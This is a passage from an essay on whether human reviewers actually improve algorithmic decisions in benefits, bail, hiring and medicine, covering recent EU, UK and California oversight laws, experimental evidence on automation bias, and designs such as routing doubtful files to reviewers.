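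The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders and benefits offices use. The rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make one doubt it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out a separate duty for organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

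These duties don't apply yet. The amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered through product safety law. A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a benefits office could run an old system for almost four more years before it has to comply.

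The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's rules by replacing the general restriction on automated decisions with permission to make them in most cases, provided that people learn about the decision and can respond to it, get a human to intervene and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so the quality of the review is a legal question as well as a practical one.

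California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If they rely on one "primarily", a term the statute doesn't define, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. They can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

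The reviewer may corroborate the software's output using the same data the software used. Suppose a tool recommends firing a warehouse worker because his output fell by half in March. The reviewer could confirm the drop from the same records and never learn that his scanner was broken. She could also interview a witness, but the law doesn't require it. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the fired worker must receive a notice saying that the employer primarily relied on the system and that a human corroborated its output. He can also ask for a description of his own data. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring and promotion too.

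### Authority, time, information and competence

In their guidance, European data protection authorities call for more than token human review. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, and may also lack enough time.

An official may have full authority to reverse any recommendation to stop a benefit. But if her manager expects 120 files a day, she has four minutes for each. If she sees only a score and a form, she can't discover that the office sent the claimant's letter to the wrong address. And if nobody has told her what the software predicts, she may take a high score to mean fraud when it means only that the person will probably stay on benefits for a long time.

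Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover authority and competence explicitly and information in part, but neither mentions time. Time is perhaps included in the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. This seems right about the official with four minutes per file, because a developer can put a warning on her screen but her employer sets the quota.

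### Why a good system is hard to improve

Even a competent reviewer can make a system's decisions worse. Suppose software makes $N$ yes-or-no recommendations and gets $w$ of them wrong. The reviewer overrides a share $r$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the right ones. The number of mistakes after her review is

$$w(1-r) + (N-w)f$$

and this is smaller than $w$ only if

$$\frac{r}{f} > \frac{N-w}{w}$$

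If the software gets 40 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, a reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes only if she is more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. A reviewer who catches half of the errors but also overrides 5% of the correct recommendations removes 20 mistakes and adds 48. If the software got 200 wrong, the same reviewer would remove 100 mistakes and add 40. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An office that thinks wrongly stopping a benefit is much worse than wrongly paying one could let reviewers override only recommendations to stop a benefit.

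The largest collection of experiments fits this pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 studies, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The combination outperformed the better of the two when that was the human, but did worse when it was the AI.

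These are averages over very different tasks, many of them short online experiments with no consequences for anyone. They also predate most of today's language models. But as software gets more accurate, a reviewer probably still has to be more selective about which decisions to overrule to be of any use, because this follows from arithmetic. A caseworker reviewing a very accurate system would see errors so rarely that they might struggle to stay alert.

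### Judges and risk scores

Courts provide better evidence, since judges are experts and the stakes are real. At a bail hearing, an American judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The main worry is that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and others, compared judges with a model trained on several hundred thousand New York cases. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on differences in leniency between judges with similar caseloads. They took the defendants released by lenient judges, whose behaviour they could observe, and asked which of them the model would have jailed to match a stricter judge's detention rate. The model is better at spotting risk if the people it picks missed court more often than the stricter judge's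 extra detentions would imply.

In a simulation, letting the model decide which defendants to jail could have cut failures to appear and similar offences by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing these offences. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. This doesn't prove that they decided badly, because a model that predicts missed court dates ignores anything else the judges legitimately cared about. The study also replaced the judges with the model, so it didn't examine what happens when a judge reviews a model's decisions.

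In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges in a large American city who saw a recommendation based on a risk score and could override it. They used differences between judges with similar caseloads to compare the misconduct that followed each judge's decisions with the misconduct that would have followed the algorithm's decisions at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better, in both accuracy and racial fairness.

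By contrast, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that seeing the Public Safety Assessment, the pre-trial tool mentioned earlier, had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed nearly 1,900 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw it. In later work on the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others found that the tool's recommendations didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the tool, or with a language model, would have made them less accurate.

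Judges did worse than a model in New York and better than one in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Dane County tool is a simple points system, whereas the New York model was far more flexible, and the studies measured accuracy differently. An office can't infer from either study whether its own reviewers help. The difference between individual judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues may be the more useful finding, since it implies that an office should ask who reviews its decisions as well as whether anyone does.

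### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the best-known mechanism. Solove and Matsumi cite evidence that it affects experts as much as novices and that training does little to remove it. Warnings may not help much either. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the reoffending tool described earlier, as long as they were warned of its limitations. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača gave the same warnings in an experiment, and according to Solove and Matsumi, they had no significant effect on the participants' decisions.

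Recent experiments suggest that advice presented as coming from a language model influences people in a similar way. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates about equally often. When simulated AI recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. A company using such a system could truthfully report that a human had made every choice. But the participants were online and didn't answer to an employer or meet the candidates, so real recruiters may behave differently.

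Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Every doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who got only sound advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors had the training that lawmakers hope will protect against automation bias, and it didn't fully protect them.

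People can also weigh information badly without trusting the machine too much. According to Solove and Matsumi, Ben Green's review of the research found that people give more weight to the factors an algorithm emphasises. A caseworker who sees a number for "risk of long-term unemployment" may treat the whole decision as one about risk, though without the number she would have thought about the benefit of the course. She would then be using the same wrong standard as the software.

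*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes the Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-question medical questionnaire meant to identify patients at risk of misusing painkillers. Topics include family history of addiction and, for women only, childhood sexual abuse. Its creator wanted to help doctors decide whom to monitor more carefully, but some doctors have used high scores to refuse or withdraw treatment, including from women in severe chronic pain. In each case, a qualified human made the decision and had full authority to disregard the score. Any doctor could also have learned the patient's causal story by asking about her pain and how she was managing it.

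Reviewers may also override for bad reasons. The less successful judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have overreacted to striking facts about a case. A judge who remembers a released defendant who committed a terrible crime may detain the next one who resembles him. The memory feels like experience, but one rare case is poor evidence about risk.

Reviewers also have a personal incentive to follow the recommendation. Following it is usually safe for them, whereas departing from it may require a written justification and will look reckless if it goes wrong. Solove and Matsumi stress this outside pressure. Targets can increase it, like the one UnitedHealth allegedly set for rehabilitation stays. The pressure can also favour leniency. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to grant lenient bail in borderline cases when an algorithm explicitly recommended it,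 and argues that the recommendation protected them from blame if the defendant committed another crime.

When something goes wrong, the reviewer may take the blame for a decision she barely influenced. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In the Herzberg case, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the test driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, because she had been streaming a television show. But an accident investigation also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, and it is hard to stay attentive while watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. A manager like Herbert is in a worse position than the driver, because he rejected April on a biased recommendation and had no way to detect the bias.

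### Do reviewers add the facts that the system lacked?

The argument for human oversight holds only if reviewers contribute something the model can't, such as a missing fact about the person or an understanding of how the decision will affect her, and that contribution improves the outcome. Reviewers don't also have to be better than the model at forecasting in general.

Having more information than a formula doesn't guarantee that people will make better predictions. *Supervising Automated Decisions* recounts a 1943 experiment in which Theodore Sarbin compared a formula with university counsellors at predicting the grades of 162 new students. The formula used only each student's school rank and aptitude test score. The counsellors had both of these, plus other test results, an interview form and their own impressions, and did slightly worse. They didn't use the extra information systematically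 and relied too heavily on rank and aptitude score, which accounted for 49% of the variation in their predictions but only 31% of the variation in actual grades.

Researchers in the New York bail study also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from recorded facts alone. Decisions based on this model's predictions turned out better than the judges' actual decisions. The judges could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers, but whatever they took from this seems, on balance, to have added noise to their decisions.

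Other evidence supports human review. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child-welfare screening tool to show some staff the wrong scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could read the allegations and look up the family's records, which evidently didn't fit the score.

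In another child protection agency, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a field experiment, reported in *Better Together?*, that randomised whether workers saw a risk score. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers had the score. The workers didn't achieve this by following the score more closely. Notes from their discussions suggest that having it let them concentrate on other details of the allegation. If so, the facts that the reviewers added helped. But the evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect itself, because the researchers randomised access to the score and not what workers discussed.

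In an experiment with professional radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's assessment of an X-ray and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. The history improved diagnoses. The AI's assessment didn't do so on average, because radiologists gave it too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen in the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it would usually be best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, rather than to both.

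This evidence all concerns facts about the individual. There is much less evidence that reviewers add *causal* understanding, partly because most studies don't look for it. A judge might release a man because a month in jail would lose him his job and make him more likely to offend later. If he then misses a court date, a study that counts only missed court dates will record her decision as an error. So some overrides that look random may reflect knowledge of effects that nobody measured, though there is little reason to assume that most do.

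Job centres offer a more direct test because their goal is to choose the programme that helps most. Michael Lechner and Jeffrey Smith (2007) used Swiss records from 1998 to estimate how different programmes affected different types of jobseeker, then checked how well caseworkers had matched people to programmes. The caseworkers did roughly as well as random assignment would have. They had met the jobseekers and no doubt understood that programmes have effects, but they still couldn't tell who would benefit. The later Belgian work on policy trees reached a similar conclusion.

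Lechner and Smith caution that caseworkers may have been trying to give the most expensive help to the worst off, or may have had to fill quotas for particular programmes. The estimates also depend on the records capturing whatever influenced both the assignment and the outcome. Still, the result is not surprising, because a caseworker can see that a woman took a course and found work, but not what would have happened to her without it. A caseworker can therefore become very confident over twenty years while learning little about the courses' effects.

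Having causal concepts can even lead people astray. *Supervising Automated Decisions* lists human failings that include seeing patterns in sparse data and then supplying causal explanations for them. A caseworker who notices that three men with tattoos dropped out of a course can easily invent a reason why tattooed men lack discipline. She is using a causal concept, as premise 3 predicts, and the jobseeker with a tattoo is worse off as a result.

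### Is the comparison with humans fair?

Solove and Matsumi reject two arguments for using algorithms in decisions about people as too optimistic. The "Awful Human Argument", which people who favour automation often make, is that human decisions are so bad that a machine is bound to be an improvement. The "Better Together Argument" is that a human with an algorithm decides better than a human alone, because more information is better than less. Solove and Matsumi argue that human and machine decisions differ in kind and that nobody has a workable way to combine them.

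Solove and Matsumi think that inconsistency among human officials can reduce the harm done by prejudice. Software applies the same prejudice to everyone at great speed, while prejudiced officials differ, so an applicant whom one official rejects may do better with another. Solove and Matsumi add that this inconsistency may also reflect society's uncertainty about the right answer.

This argument has some merit, because if every lender uses the same flawed score, a person may be unable to borrow anywhere. But inconsistency is little help to someone whose case went to the wrong official, and a consistent fault is much easier to find. Obermeyer and colleagues could audit the health-care score because it scored 50,000 patients in the same way, and the fault could be corrected for all of them by changing the target the score predicted. Neither would have been possible with the private hunches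 of several hundred doctors.

Solove and Matsumi's argument about goals is stronger. We can call an algorithm more accurate than a judge only if we know what the right decision was. There may be a fact about whether someone is guilty, but the right length for a sentence depends on what punishment is for. The Awful Human Argument is therefore strongest where people agree on the target and can check it later. It was quite strong for Sarbin's grades and is much weaker for sentencing.

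However, none of this rescues premise 3. If humans and machines fail in different ways, a human reviewer could in principle catch what the machine misses, but the machine's faults may also be the ones the reviewer is worst at noticing. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in people's supervision of AI systems, including limited attention, limited expertise and limited counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would otherwise have happened). The paper is about training and monitoring AI agents, not benefits offices, but it counts counterfactual reasoning among human supervisors' weaknesses, whereas the argument under test treats it as their main strength.

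### Ways of arranging a review

If ordinary review often fails, an office might change when the reviewer sees the score, what she sees or which files she gets.

A reviewer could record her own view before seeing the software's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first, and found that they reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than showing explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, so reviewers may look for ways around them. Forming a view first also takes about as long as deciding without software, so an office that bought the software to save labour has a motive to drop this step.

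Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse arrangement, in which software reviews people's decisions, at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. They gave clinicians a language model that checked their notes and interrupted only when it detected a possible mistake, leaving the decision to the person who had met the patient. Over about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent doctors. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study, and patients didn't report significantly better health, but it was a large test in real clinics. A benefits office could try the same approach, using software to look for lost letters or evidence that an official had overlooked.

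Another option is to show estimated effects instead of risks. A caseworker would see that a course is estimated to raise a jobseeker's chance of work from 50% to 80%, instead of seeing that her risk of unemployment is 50%. The caseworker could then concentrate on whether something about the jobseeker makes the estimate wrong for her. But caseworkers may trust an effect estimate as uncritically as a risk score, and it is harder to check because nobody ever observes an individual effect. Causal information may also not lead caseworkers to reason causally, so an office would want to test the two displays first. It could randomly assign each display to half of its caseworkers and compare how many of their jobseekers find work.

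Routing changes which files a person reads. Suppose the office from the earlier calculation has 160 hours of a reviewer's time for 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them wrong. It could send her all 1,000 files, or only 100 doubtful or contested ones, which contain 25 of the errors. In both cases she catches half of the errors she sees.

| Files she reviews | Wrong recommendations among them | Time per file | Errors she catches | Share of right recommendations she can override before review does net harm |
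|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 9.6 minutes | 20 | 2.1% |
| 100 doubtful ones | 25 | 96 minutes | 12.5 | 16.7% |

With routing, the reviewer can be much less selective and still do more good than harm. She also has time to phone the claimant, so she might catch well over half of the errors. But 15 errors go through unreviewed, and they may be the worst ones. Software that flags low-confidence files won't flag the amputee whose form records no foot problems, because nothing on the form looks doubtful.

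Appeals cover some of this gap because the person affected often knows facts missing from the file, such as that the letter never came. An appeal is designed to bring in new facts, which a second reading of the same file can't do. But it depends on her finding out that a machine was involved, understanding roughly why the decision went against her, and having the energy to object while her income has stopped. The rights to information and explanation in the European cases therefore matter practically as well as legally. People who are ill or can't read the decision letter will appeal less often, so an office shouldn't treat a low appeal rate as proof that its decisions are good.

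Whichever design an office chooses, it can test its reviewers by slipping files with known errors into their work. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that sometimes add the image of a weapon to a scan. A benefits office could plant a misaddressed letter, an impossible date, and a recommendation that mistakes the motivation of the people who took a course for the effect of the course. If reviewers catch the first two errors but miss the third, they are catching clerical errors but not supplying the causal judgement that justified hiring them.

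### When review becomes an excuse

Green's main objection is that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. The policies then make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The tool's makers and the agency that bought it can both shift responsibility to a low-ranking caseworker.

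The case of Eric Loomis, which led to the COMPAS warnings, seems to be an example. As *Supervising Automated Decisions* explains, a judge cited Loomis's COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, though he couldn't examine how the company had calculated them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this partly because the scores weren't "determinative" and judges could disagree with them. The chapter argues that the court relied on the wrong safeguard. If no one can show that a tool considers the right things in the right way, a judge doesn't know how much weight to give its score, and being free to ignore it doesn't help her decide when she should.

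One can accept this and still want a human reviewer. Removing the caseworker wouldn't fix a bad score, and the amputee would lose the one person who might notice it. Green would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do the job it gives them. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. For the Austrian service, this would have meant showing before launch that the middle group really gained most from its courses, and that advisers could recognise the people for whom this was false. An adviser with a few minutes and the power to override a score could not have shown either of these things.
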